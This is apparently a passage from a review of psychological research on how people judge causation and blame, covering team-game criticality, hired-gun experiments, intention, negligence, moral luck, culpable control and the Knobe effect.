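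People judge pivotality by looking back from the outcome. Lagnado and colleagues argue that people also consider criticality, which is how important someone's contribution seemed before anybody acted. In their simplest measure of criticality, a person whose contribution is necessary for success scores 1, and people who can stand in for one another split that 1 equally.

Pivotality and criticality can differ. Suppose Ben is on duty with a colleague, Dora, in a yard where either of them can clear the drain alone. Both stay in the canteen and the cellar floods. Ben's pivotality is 1, because he could have prevented the flood by himself. His criticality is 1/2, because Dora could have done the job instead. In another yard, the grate over the drain takes two people to lift. If both stay in the canteen there, Ben's criticality is 1, because nobody can clear the drain without him. But his pivotality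 is 1/2, because Dora would also have had to turn up for his presence to matter.

The model predicts responsibility ratings by adding w × criticality and (1 − w) × pivotality to a constant, where w is the weight on criticality. Without the constant, Ben scores 1 − w/2 in the yard where one person is enough and (1 + w)/2 in the yard that needs two. His predicted responsibility is higher in the two-person yard only if w is greater than 1/2.

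Lagnado and colleagues ran an experiment using a game show in which a team's result depended on which of its members passed a dot-clicking task. When every member failed, the 40 participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed (high criticality) than if one success would have been enough (low criticality). Ratings also depended on how close a player was to being pivotal, meaning that a change in that player's result alone would have changed the team's. In a set of challenges where player A was always necessary, A's average responsibility rating rose from 48 out of 100 when two changes would have made A pivotal, to 58 when one would have, and to 82 or 90 when A already was. Across all the challenges, the predictions of a model combining criticality and pivotality correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for pivotality alone and 0.67 for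 criticality alone.

The word "responsible" is ambiguous, and losing a game is hardly a moral offence, so these ratings probably reflect judgements of causation more than blame. Lagnado and colleagues also review an earlier game with a result about blame. Players had to guess the number of triangles in a figure, and under one rule the team lost if anyone's guess was off by more than two. Players who were off by four got more blame for a loss than players off by three, although either mistake was enough to lose the game.

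### The hired-gun studies

In the team games, everyone acts independently. Outside them, one person often gets another to do the harm. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with British participants. An instigator tells an executor to attack someone, the executor does so, and in most of the stories the victim dies. American and British criminal law generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who carries it out.

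In Study 1, 90 participants read that the instigator had met the executor, given him specific instructions for an attack and told him to make it look like an accident. The victim died of her injuries. Participants rated how far each man caused the death, how blameworthy he was for it and how much punishment he deserved. They gave each rating once freely and once with the two men's ratings adding up to 100, and the researchers converted both sets to shares and averaged them. On average, participants attributed 58 per cent of the causation to the executor and 42 per cent to the instigator. They split the blame 54 to 46, and the split for punishment was almost the same.

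One possible reason is that the executor was closer to the death. In Study 2, with 256 participants and three stories, the researchers moved both men further from the final harm by adding an event between it and the attack. In one story, the victim survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg, which later causes a fatal fall downstairs. Participants still rated the executor higher on every measure. The extra event slightly lowered ratings of both men on cause (p = .029) and punishment (p = .021), but had no significant effect on blame (p = .238). It also made the outcome seem less foreseeable.

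The instructions in these stories were to attack the victim, so it was unclear whether anyone wanted her dead. Study 3 removed this ambiguity. Its 136 participants each read one of four versions, in which each man meant either to kill or only to "rough up" the victim. She died in every version. When the instigator had wanted only to injure her, participants rated him lower than the executor on cause, blame and punishment, but the differences were no longer significant when he had wanted her dead. The executor's intent had no detectable effect on these differences, but the study was too small to detect a modest one.

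Participants in Study 3 also drew diagrams of what had caused what, and 72 per cent drew a chain from instigator to executor to victim. A third of these participants added an arrow directly from the instigator to the victim. The type of diagram did not predict how much causation participants assigned to each man, which suggests that people who agree about the structure of an event can still disagree about who was more of a cause.

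Study 4 used three stories with 384 participants and varied both men's intent and their proximity to the death. Participants again rated the executor higher on cause, blame, punishment and foreseeability. Proximity now affected only the foreseeability ratings, not those for cause (p = .517) or blame (p = .860). Cheung and colleagues suggest that participants who knew what each man intended paid less attention to how directly he had brought the death about.

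Both men's intentions now mattered. On every measure, the gap between the two men's ratings narrowed when the instigator intended the death and widened when the executor did. For cause and blame, however, only the gap changed significantly, not either man's own ratings. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the instigator's intent to kill reduces blame for the executor, but Study 4 gives that conclusion little support. Individual ratings changed most clearly for foreseeability. When either man intended to kill, participants judged the death much more foreseeable to him and thought he deserved more punishment, though the effect on punishment was smaller.

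Participants also estimated how likely the death would have been without each man. They put it at 15 per cent without the instigator and 23 per cent without the executor, since they thought the instigator would probably have hired somebody else. On the basic simulation calculation, the instigator should score about 0.85 and the executor about 0.77, but participants rated the executor higher. Those who thought the instigator would have found another killer rated him as more of a cause and blamed him more, but the estimates did not predict the executor's ratings.

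So a theory based only on whether the death would still have happened can't explain these results. The executor's use of physical force would explain them, as a process theory predicts. So would how-causation, because small changes in the attack alter the injuries more than small changes in the instructions do. But the executor also acts last and has the final chance to back out, which might explain the results too. Cheung and colleagues propose a story in which the executor poisons the victim's drink and the victim dies at once. This would remove the physical attack but keep the death close in time to the executor's act.

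### When ratings of cause and blame come apart

The instigator gets more blame than his share of the causation would suggest. In Study 1 he was 17 points below the executor on cause but only 8 points below on blame. Study 3 has a similar pattern among participants who read that the instigator wanted only an injury. Of these, 76 per cent gave the executor the maximum rating for cause and 33 per cent gave it to the instigator. For blame, 73 per cent gave the maximum to the executor and 45 per cent to the instigator.

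Study 2 provides much weaker evidence for this. The later event significantly lowered ratings of cause and did not significantly lower ratings of blame, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The effect on cause was also small, and it disappeared in Study 4.

This kind of gap is compatible with causation being a precondition for blame, because blame can require causation without rising in proportion to it. In the Path Model, the amount of blame depends mainly on the steps after causality. The instigator plainly counts as a cause and he planned the attack, so he can deserve nearly as much blame as the man who carried it out. The gap does count against a simpler theory that people assign blame in proportion to causal contribution.

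Researchers would need to find people who blame someone for a death while saying that person played no causal role in it to challenge the conceptual version of the claim. They can't identify such people from average ratings, and hired-gun stories are a poor test because the gunman and the man who hired him both obviously contributed. Even a participant who blamed the instigator but gave him no causal role might be blaming him for the plan rather than for the death.

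The results on intent are harder to reconcile with the processing version, on which people settle the cause before they consider intention. In Studies 3 and 4, the difference between the two men's *cause* ratings depended on what they had intended, although the killing and the chain of events leading to it were otherwise the same. People therefore don't seem to have finished judging the cause by the time they learn about intentions. Intent could affect the ratings without any influence from blame, because a man who wants someone dead will try again if his first plan fails, so the death depends more firmly on him. The answers about hiring another killer fit that explanation. But the same pattern could arise if people already wanted to blame the instigator and raised his causal rating to match. Other research has also found that breaking a norm can make someone seem more of a cause.

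## How do intention and foreseeability change blame for a harm someone caused?

Ada deserves much more blame if she floods a cellar out of spite than if she floods it without knowing that the drain is blocked. Experimenters can vary what an agent wanted, believed or should have realised while keeping the physical events the same. They can test more directly how much blame depends on causation by keeping the agent's bad intentions and either removing the harm or giving it another cause.

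### What counts as doing something on purpose

In 1997, Malle and Joshua Knobe studied how ordinary people use the word "intentionally". Participants who rated a list of behaviours agreed closely about which were intentional, whether or not the researchers gave them a definition. When other participants had to define the term, they reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. A further study, which asked about particular actions, found that people also require skill before they call an action intentional. Chandrashekar, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the rating study with samples of 46 and 817 people. Agreement was again high with or without the definition, so people seem to have the concept already.

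Ada meets all five conditions in the version of the flood where she has a grudge. If she thinks the drain is clear, she lacks the belief, and the flood surprises her. She has the desire without the intention if she wishes for years that the cellar would flood but never decides to do anything about it. She lacks awareness if she has planned the flood for tonight but leans on the valve this afternoon while talking on the phone. She lacks skill if she has terrible aim, throws a spanner at the valve from across the yard and happens to knock it open. Most people would probably hesitate to say that she opened it intentionally in that case, although she was trying to.

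People don't apply the conditions for intentional action strictly, since they call some harmful side effects intentional that the agent foresaw but didn't want. Still, the everyday concept of intentionality is fairly orderly, and Malle and Nelson (2003) contrast it with the "bewildering variety" of related concepts in law.

### Belief, desire and a burned hand

Intending a harm usually means both wanting it and expecting it. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied the two separately. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The story has eight versions, which differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether the metal burns the partner or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote seven more stories on the same plan. Each participant read eight stories and answered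 one kind of question about all of them on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 160 people answered each kind of question.

In a later experiment, the partner was always burned. Either Jenny's welding caused the burn, or the partner let go of Jenny's piece in time and was then burned by picking up a different piece of hot metal. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

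| Judgement | What varied besides belief and desire | Belief | Desire | Harm or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Whether any harm occurred | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | Whether any harm occurred | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | Whether any harm occurred | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | Whether any harm occurred | 38% | 30% | 20% |
| Wrongness | Whether the agent caused the harm | 64% | 18% | 6% |
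| Blame | Whether the agent caused the harm | 25% | 3% | 56% |
| Punishment | Whether the agent caused the harm | 36% | 10% | 36% |

Whether harm occurred hardly affected how wrong people judged an act to be, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Belief mattered at least as much as desire throughout. These results suggest that people would condemn Ada more if she knew the cellar would flood and only wanted a clean tank than if she hoped for a flood but didn't expect one.

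The percentages depend on how vividly the stories present each fact, so they aren't fixed weights. Guglielmo adds that Cushman's participants read exactly what Jenny wanted and believed. Observers normally have to infer these things, and may do so partly from the harm.

Some participants might have taken "blame" to mean only causation, which would explain why the harm affected their judgements. Cushman replies that outcomes affected punishment about as much as they affected blame, and that a question about punishment can't be understood as purely causal.

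Jenny's beliefs and desires affected blame about as strongly when her partner let go in time as when her partner was burned. Older theorists would have expected her malice not to matter without a burn, because they held that blame requires a harm the agent caused. The result is weak evidence against that conceptual claim, because Cushman didn't say what the blame was for, and participants could have blamed Jenny for trying. But it does mean that people don't need a harmful result before they start judging what someone believed and wanted.

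### When the harm has another cause

Participants were much more lenient when the partner picked up a different piece of hot metal. They blamed Jenny less than other participants did when nobody was hurt. This is peculiar because Jenny's intentions and actions were the same in both cases, and the partner was worse off when Jenny was blamed less.

Cushman calls this effect blame blocking and attributes it to competition between two mental processes. In one, people start with a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start with an action and consider the beliefs and desires behind it. If there is no harm, there is no cause to look for, so Jenny's malice determines the blame. If there is a burn from another source, people identify that source as the cause and never weigh her malice. A single process that checked causation first would excuse Jenny in both cases, since she causes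 no burn in either.

In Cushman's last experiment, participants acted as jurors and chose a prison term for Brown, a character in a story about two runners. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the other runner Smith's salad, wrongly believing that Smith has a deadly allergy to them. Smith is unharmed in one version, and in the other he dies because the salad also contains hazelnuts, which have nothing to do with Brown. With 200 people reading each version, 19.5 per cent gave Brown no punishment when Smith was unharmed, and 34.5 per cent when Smith died. In a second sample, with 100 people per version, the figures were 16 and 45 per cent. Those who punished Brown gave similar sentences in both versions.

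This all-or-nothing pattern fits the idea of blocking, but it may have a simpler cause. Jurors hearing "the case against Brown" after a death may assume that the charge is murder, of which he is innocent. If no one died, the only possible charge is attempted murder. The published story also gives the hazelnut allergy to Brown instead of Smith, which would have confused participants if they saw the same wording.

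Cushman argues that the second hot piece of metal didn't simply distract people from Jenny, because a distraction should have lowered wrongness ratings too. But wrongness ratings were lower in that experiment, by a small but statistically reliable amount. Blame dropped much more, so distraction is unlikely to explain the whole drop in blame.

More recent evidence is less favourable to Cushman's account. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* (2024) reports a study of intent, outcome and causality in which 144 French psychology students each rated 60 scenarios from 0 to 6, once after learning the agent's intent and again after learning what happened. In the final ratings, intent made a difference of 2.46 points, and whether the agent or something else caused the harm made a difference of 0.90. The effect of causation was slightly larger for blame (0.98) than for wrongness (0.82),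 as Cushman would predict, but the weight of intent did not differ reliably between the two judgements.

The averages also show no blame blocking. Across all the questions, the students gave an average rating of 2.82 when something else had caused the harm and 2.49 when there was no harm, so they were a little harsher on the agent in the situation where Cushman's participants were more lenient. This is possibly because they had already committed to a rating based on intent before they heard about the harm. Blame blocking may depend on people hearing the whole story at once.

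The researchers also recorded the path of the computer mouse towards each answer. In the second rating, intent affected the path almost immediately, while causality had a steady effect only from about 60 per cent of the way through. The students had learned the intent earlier, so the design more or less guaranteed this order, which makes the result weak evidence against the claim that people process causation first.

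Blame blocking, where it occurs, is compatible with the Path Model. When nobody gets hurt, the event that violates a norm is Jenny's attempt, which she clearly carried out. If someone is burned, observers may treat the burn as the event instead, and then rule Jenny out at the causality step because she did not cause it.

### What Ada foresaw and what she should have foreseen

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the main events in sequences that ended badly. Participants rated intentional actions as both more blameworthy and more causal than unintentional ones. They also rated later events higher than earlier ones, much as people in the subsequent hired-gun studies did with the gunman. A second experiment also varied foreseeability, and participants gave the action higher ratings for both blame and cause when the harm was highly foreseeable.

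Almost any theory would predict the effect on blame, but the effect on judgements of cause is harder to explain, because Ada's expectations don't change where the water flows. Lagnado and Channon think their results fit best with Alicke's theory that wanting to blame someone affects judgements of cause. Gilbert reports experiments that point to a different explanation. Participants rated a character called Julia as more of a cause when she had knowledge than when she didn't. They could think of ways to prevent the outcome in either case, but those ways were more under her control when she had knowledge. The more control they thought she had, the higher they rated her as a cause.

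Control could also affect blame by changing perceived causation. Martin and Cushman (2016) consider the possibility that people forgive uncontrollable acts because they no longer see the agent as the cause. They note that this seems less plausible at first, since people readily treat inanimate things as causes, such as a falling branch that breaks a window despite having no control over anything.

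Foreseeability can be subjective, meaning how likely the agent thought the harm was, or objective, meaning how likely it was on the information a reasonable person in that position would have had. The two usually match, but they differ when Ada ignores the red tag, because she doesn't expect a flood and a careful person would have.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. It typically involves a harm that was objectively but not subjectively foreseeable, meaning that the person should have foreseen it but didn't, and people blame them for it. In the Path Model, negligence falls on the branch for accidents, where Ada's ignorance doesn't excuse her because she is to blame for it too.

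Courts apply a similar standard. Kupfer and colleagues describe how Anglo-American criminal law generally punishes intentional harm most, recklessness less and negligence less again. For negligence, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done. In the 1971 English case *Nettleship v Weston*, the court judged a learner driver by the standard of a qualified one. A learner may be unable to meet that standard, so the law can find someone negligent even when the Path Model would largely excuse them for lack of capacity.

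### Why worse outcomes bring more blame

*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) starts from a story that Alicke and Davis used in 1989. Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs, fetches a gun and fatally shoots a man in his daughter's room. Participants rated his blame at an average of 3.61 out of 10 when the man turned out to be a burglar and 5.78 when he was an innocent family friend, although Garmess knew the same things in both versions when he fired. Philosophers call this effect of outcome on blame moral luck, and they disagree about whether it can ever be fair.

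Outcome effects are usually smaller than Cushman's 22 per cent. A 2000 meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt found that the severity of an outcome correlated on average .08 with judgements of responsibility and .17 with blame, so severity accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in blame. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Cushman compared harm with no harm rather than greater with lesser harm. Cushman also averaged each story's ratings across people before the analysis, which removed most of the disagreement between individuals.

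The outcome's effect on blame, even if small, may come from what it reveals about the agent's beliefs. Suppose Ada glances at the drain and concludes it is clear. If a flood follows, she was wrong, and otherwise she was probably right. Liane Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe argued in 2010 that people blame the unlucky agent largely for holding a false belief, which they tend to see as poorly justified. On this account, Ada looks worse after a flood because her glance now seems inadequate.

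Nobes and colleagues offer a related explanation based on negligence. They argue that people who hear about an accident without knowing what precautions were taken assume the agent was careless, and assume more carelessness when the result is worse. Cushman never said whether Jenny had taken precautions. Participants who read about a burn could reasonably think she should have asked the teacher about the heat or told her partner to wear gloves.

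To test this, Nobes and colleagues gave 300 people versions of the Garmess story in which he used either a gun or a baseball bat, and killed either a burglar or a friend. The weapon and the victim's identity had only slight effects, but participants' ratings of his negligence were strongly related to how much they blamed and punished him and how wrong they thought he was. In a second experiment, with 241 people, the versions differed in whether he carried a weapon and whether the man he took for an intruder got hurt. How negligent he seemed again made a large difference to all three judgements, but this time punishment also depended strongly and directly on the outcome.

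These results support the negligence account of blame, but they don't show whether people judge negligence or blame first. The first experiment varied how careful Garmess actually was by changing his weapon, and this made little difference. The strong relationship is between each person's ratings of negligence and blame, and someone who already wants to blame Garmess may call him negligent to justify it. Earlier attempts to remove his negligence gave conflicting results. Enzle and Hawkins found in 1992 that the victim's identity didn't affect blame if Garmess used a bat, but in 2004 Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis still found a small effect when he was unarmed and only called out.

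Kneer and Machery got better evidence in 2019 by showing the same participants both a lucky and an unlucky agent. The outcome affected participants' judgements of punishment but not of blame or wrongness. When different people judged each case, the outcome affected all the judgements, almost entirely because the unlucky agent seemed more negligent. People who see both cases together can tell that the conduct was the same, and most apparently don't think the result alone should change the blame. Some may also have been trying to look consistent.

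### When a plan succeeds by accident

Ada is crossing the yard to flood the cellar when she trips over a hose, falls against the valve and opens it. She wanted the flood and caused it, but not in the way she planned. Philosophers and psychologists call this deviant causation. It differs from the poppy seed case, in which Brown contributed nothing to Smith's death.

In four studies reported in 2003, David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Paul Bloom found that people gave less blame when an intended harm came about in an unusual way, even though the cause, the intention and the outcome were all present. This result is hard to explain if blame is simply the sum of those three elements. Pizarro and his co-authors concluded that the reduction came from gut feelings rather than deliberate reasoning.

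Malle's concept of intentional action can explain the reduction in blame without any additional factor. Ada had an intention, but she used no skill to open the valve and wasn't carrying out the intention as she fell. Observers can therefore treat her behaviour as an unfinished attempt followed by an accident. She deserves blame for what she was about to do, but she didn't flood the cellar intentionally. If this is right, the reduction should be largest where people most doubt that the harm was intentional and disappear where they have no doubt.

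The law does not always make the same allowance. If someone shoots at one person and kills a bystander by mistake, the doctrine of transferred intent lets prosecutors charge murder as if the bullet had hit its target. *Causal deviance and the ascription of intent and blame* (Rogers, Alicke and colleagues, 2019) suggests that ordinary observers can be equally unforgiving, particularly towards people they dislike. Unusual sequences of events leave a lot of room for interpretation, and the paper argues that people use it to support the blame they already want to assign.

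In one study, 93 students read about Melissa, who hears an intruder and fires at a window to scare him off. The bullet ricochets and misses her neighbour Arnold by less than an inch. Some students read that everyone disliked Melissa, and others that everyone disliked Arnold. Those who read that everyone disliked Melissa blamed her more (6.81 against 5.00), thought more strongly that she should have foreseen the harm (6.98 against 5.60) and rated her intent to injure Arnold higher (4.69 against 3.20). The ratings fitted a statistical model in which dislike raised blame, blame raised perceived foreseeability, and perceived foreseeability raised perceived intent.

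The fit is poor evidence for that order, because the study measured all three judgements without manipulating any of them. The indirect effect was also barely distinguishable from zero. A quarrelsome person might be more likely to want to hurt a neighbour, so some of the rise in perceived intent could be a sensible inference from Melissa's character.

### When mental states count for less

People don't always give intention the same weight. Kupfer and colleagues review experiments in which participants did a second mental task while judging. Participants could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged accidents more harshly than they did without the extra task. The task didn't change how they judged failed attempts. One explanation is that excusing an accident takes effort, because the observer has to override a reaction to the harm.

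Blame for accidents also changes with age. Three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but until about seven, how much punishment they think it deserves depends heavily on the outcome. From about 60, adults judge accidents more harshly again, and they also see more negligence in them. Kupfer and colleagues conclude that young children and older adults may care about a different mental state, carelessness, rather than ignoring mental states altogether.

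Observers also use excuses selectively. In a 2019 study by Monroe and Malle, when strongly partisan Americans learned that a violation was accidental or done for a good reason, they reduced their blame less for political opponents than for their own side. They had the same excusing facts about both groups, so a difference in what they knew can't explain the result.

In the largest cross-cultural comparison, a 2016 study by H. Clark Barrett and colleagues, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies in the Global South. Kupfer and colleagues connect this difference with dense kinship and collective responsibility, which may make agreeing about who did what more useful than arguing about motives. However, the weight of intention also varied between scenarios within every society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in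 their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters by observable actions and outcomes alone.

Negligence also complicates these comparisons. In the story about accidental injury, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the face, badly bruising his eye. Nobes and colleagues object that some participants may have thought the man who tripped should have watched where he was going. In a later study with the same story, Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts at harm. They may have given less weight to the man's mental state, or they may have expected him to be more careful. To find out which, researchers would need to state how careful he was.

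People may also respond to a wrong without regard to intention, even when they understand that intention matters to blame. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe responses to incest in Madagascar, where people expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related. The punishment falls on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet people there understand how intention matters to wrongdoing, including incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that people there are considering two issues at once, one about blame and a more troubling one about society itself. A researcher who recorded only who had to repair the damage might wrongly conclude that intention made no difference to blame there.

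## Does the wish to blame distort the judgement of cause?

Suppose the neighbour has disliked Ada for years. When he finds water in the cellar he thinks of her at once, and by the time anyone mentions Ben and the blocked drain, he is sure that Ada caused the flood. If people often judge like this, they don't work out the cause before deciding on blame. The hired-gun experiments already gave some reason to suspect that they do judge this way, since people's ratings of cause varied with what the two men had intended.

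Critics of the view that people judge cause before blame can argue that people evaluate a person morally before deciding who caused a harm, and that this evaluation changes their judgement of the cause. If so, the judgement of cause can't be an independent first step towards blame.

The argument that the wish to blame distorts causal judgement has several weak points. Hardly anyone has measured the early evaluation. A fact that makes someone look bad, such as a motive, might also be a good reason to think they contributed more to the harm. And participants might use the word "cause" to accuse someone while agreeing with everyone else about what physically happened.

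### Culpable control

Every harm has many but-for causes, so anyone who names "the" cause has to choose among them. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, takes three ways of choosing from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People who use the "lantern" criterion pick whatever was abnormal, because it explains why the harm happened this time. A woman whose husband has stomach ulcers might say that parsnips caused his indigestion, while his doctor might cite the ulcers. People who use the "handle" criterion pick whatever gives them the best means of controlling the effect. People who use the "stain" criterion pick the act that was most at fault, in order to blame whoever did it for the harm. Alicke set out to show that people use the stain criterion.

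He later developed this idea into the culpable control model. As Malle and colleagues describe it, observers assess three links: whether Ada meant to open the valve, whether opening it flooded the cellar, and whether she foresaw or should have foreseen the flood. The Path Model contains much the same information, but in Alicke's model observers consider the links together rather than in order. Their early reactions to Ada's character or to the damage make them want to blame her, and they then exaggerate whatever evidence supports blame.

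In the first of Alicke's 1992 studies, 174 students read about John, who is driving home at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hits another car and injures its driver. He is hurrying to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents. The crash also has a second contributor, which is oil on the road, a branch covering the stop sign, or the other driver running a stop sign. When asked for the primary cause, 69 of the 87 students who read about cocaine named John, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present. The difference was smaller when students rated how far John was a cause, from 0 to 10, with averages of 6.50 for the cocaine and 5.70 for the present. The second contributor affected this rating much more. John averaged 3.87 when the other driver had run the stop sign, and above 7 when the problem was oil or a branch.

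In the second study, 290 students read about Robert, who misses a concert after four mishaps that delayed him equally. Alicke varied which mishap was Robert's own fault. The students then listed three ways events could have gone differently so that Robert would have made it. The police stop came up in 57 answers when Robert had been speeding, compared with between 13 and 34, depending on the version, when the police had stopped him by mistake. Alicke counts these answers as judgements of cause, but the students were describing alternatives, and "He could have driven more slowly" comes to mind easily whether or not anyone wants to blame Robert.

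In the third study, the harm came at the end of a chain of events. In one story, someone tells a woman called Hilary about some jewellery. Hilary gets a job at the house and tries to steal the jewellery, and the owner eventually falls downstairs and breaks a leg. Students rated the person who told Hilary as more of a cause of the broken leg when that person's motive was bad (3.42) than when it was good (1.14). Alicke argues that the motive can't matter so far down the chain, because the person had no further part in events. But someone with a bad motive may have wanted Hilary to steal the jewellery, which would make the later events less of a coincidence.

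The fourth study compared the effect of malice with the effect of the physical facts. In it, 382 students read a story in which Jack Starn poisons his business partner's dinner, either to gain control of their company or by carelessly picking up the wrong jar. The partner dies, and the autopsy shows how much the poison and a liver disorder each contributed. The table shows the students' causal rating of the poisoning minus their average rating of three other possible causes, averaged over two versions of the partner's illness.

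| What the autopsy showed | Deliberate poisoning | Accidental poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The poison alone killed him | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| The poison killed him only because he was ill | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| The poison or the illness would have been enough | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| The illness killed him and the poison was too weak | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Overall, malice raised Starn's score by 0.81. Whether the partner would have lived without the poison changed it by 5.93. In these averages, malice made a difference only where the poison and the illness both contributed to the death, and none where the poison had no effect. Alicke found no significant interaction between intent and the autopsy result, so that pattern might be due to chance.

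More recent research supports this, though. Goulette et al. (2023), in *Blame-validation*, varied an agent's motives and made the link between the action and the harm strong, weak or absent. When the link was absent, something else had caused the harm first. Bad motives raised causal ratings when the link was strong, and in the second study when it was weak. Whatever the motive, participants rated the agent as less of a cause when the link was weak. So people who disapprove of someone seem to exaggerate a causal contribution that exists rather than invent one.

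### The chairman and the missing pens

The most famous evidence that moral evaluation affects other judgements is about intention. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout. Of those who read the harm version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, whereas 77 per cent of those who read the help version said that he did not help it intentionally.

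Knobe got similar results from 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. These ratings correlated at .53 with judgements of intentionality. Knobe suggests that the gap between blame and praise may explain why people call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones. The correlation alone can't show this, because it would also appear if judging a side effect intentional led people to blame the agent.

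The Knobe effect is well established. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm version 90.5 per cent said he acted intentionally, and in the help version 92.5 per cent said he did not. The difference was larger than in nearly all earlier studies. Its size varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent was a manager, but not with personality. The paper concludes that no single explanation can be right for everybody. That seems too strong, since one mental process could operate in everyone and still affect some people's answers more than others'.

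Many people treat Knobe's chairman case as a counterexample to Malle's Path Model, and it may be one, but it is little evidence about judgements of cause. The chairman's decision brings about the side effect in both versions, and Knobe didn't ask participants about cause. A participant could decide that the chairman caused the harm, then blame him, and only then call the harm intentional. That order would conflict with the Path Model, which puts the judgement of intentionality before blame, but the judgement of cause would still come first.

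Knobe and Fraser tested judgements of causation directly in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). In their best-known story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not, and she has repeatedly emailed reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen at about the same time. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

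Alicke thinks such results show that a desire to blame biases people's causal judgements. Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, suggests instead that moral considerations are part of how people normally understand minds and causes, so they make no error in singling out the professor. On either interpretation, some moral judgement has to come before the causal one. But as Malle and colleagues point out, nobody had measured this initial judgement, and researchers can hardly measure it with written stories that present all the facts at once.

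### Alternatives that come easily to mind

Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe proposed in 2009 that norms affect causal judgement by influencing which alternatives people consider. People mostly consider alternatives in which something normal replaces something abnormal, so the abnormal event stands out as the one that made the difference. This applies Feinberg's lantern to broken rules as well as to rare events. The professor broke a rule, so it is easy to imagine him keeping it, in which case the receptionist would have had a pen. She would also have had one if the assistant had taken nothing, but there is no particular reason to think of that.

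"Norm" has a broad meaning here. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) separates descriptive norms, about what usually happens, from prescriptive ones, which include morality, law, company policy and the proper functioning of a machine. One of Hitchcock and Knobe's examples involves proper functioning. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, and a wish to blame the wire can't explain that judgement.

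In another of their examples, someone breaks a rule but no harm results. A doctor and a pharmacist both have to approve a drug for a patient. The doctor approves it against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People see the doctor as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist, though a recovery is not something they can blame the doctor for. Alicke could still reply that people disapprove of the doctor and that this affects their judgement of cause.

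Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe derived a sharper prediction in 2017. Suppose Ada breaks a rule by emptying her tank, while Cleo empties hers as usual. If the cellar floods only when both tanks empty, people will readily imagine Ada keeping the rule and preventing the flood, so her breach should make her seem more of a cause. If either tank is enough, imagining her keeping the rule changes nothing, because Cleo's water floods the cellar anyway. Ada can then get causal credit only when people imagine her emptying her tank and her water being enough on its own. People imagine this less often when emptying it is against the rules, so breaking the rule should make her seem less of a cause.

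Icard and his co-authors found this reversal in two experiments. A desire to blame does not easily explain it, because Ada has broken the same rule in both cases, and anyone who wanted to blame her for the flood would want to in both. Such a desire may still affect judgements in other cases, but these results show that a moral rule can change a causal judgement without it.

Imagined alternatives are also central to Barbara Spellman and Elizabeth Gilbert's two-way account, in which these alternatives influence judgements of both cause and blame. Gilbert found that people rate a knowledgeable agent as more of a cause. This is hard to reconcile with the strict order of the Path Model, in which observers consider what an agent knew only after they have judged cause. But the finding doesn't show that anyone wanted to blame the agent.

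### What participants think the question means

When the receptionist asks, "Who caused this?", she probably wants to know whose fault it is. Malle and colleagues think Knobe and Fraser's participants understood the question that way. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann similarly argued in 2016 that "cause" can mean either bringing something about or being accountable for it. Participants who name the professor may know that the two missing pens contributed equally. If so, moral evaluation affects which question people answer without changing their beliefs about the causes.

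Malle's laboratory had already applied this kind of argument to the chairman. Guglielmo and Malle's *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) reports six studies. In four, participants' judgements of intentionality followed what the agent seemed to want, for moral and non-moral actions alike. In the other two, participants chose the most accurate of several descriptions instead of answering yes or no. Only 1 per cent chose "intentionally" for the chairman's harm to the environment, while 86 per cent chose "knowingly".

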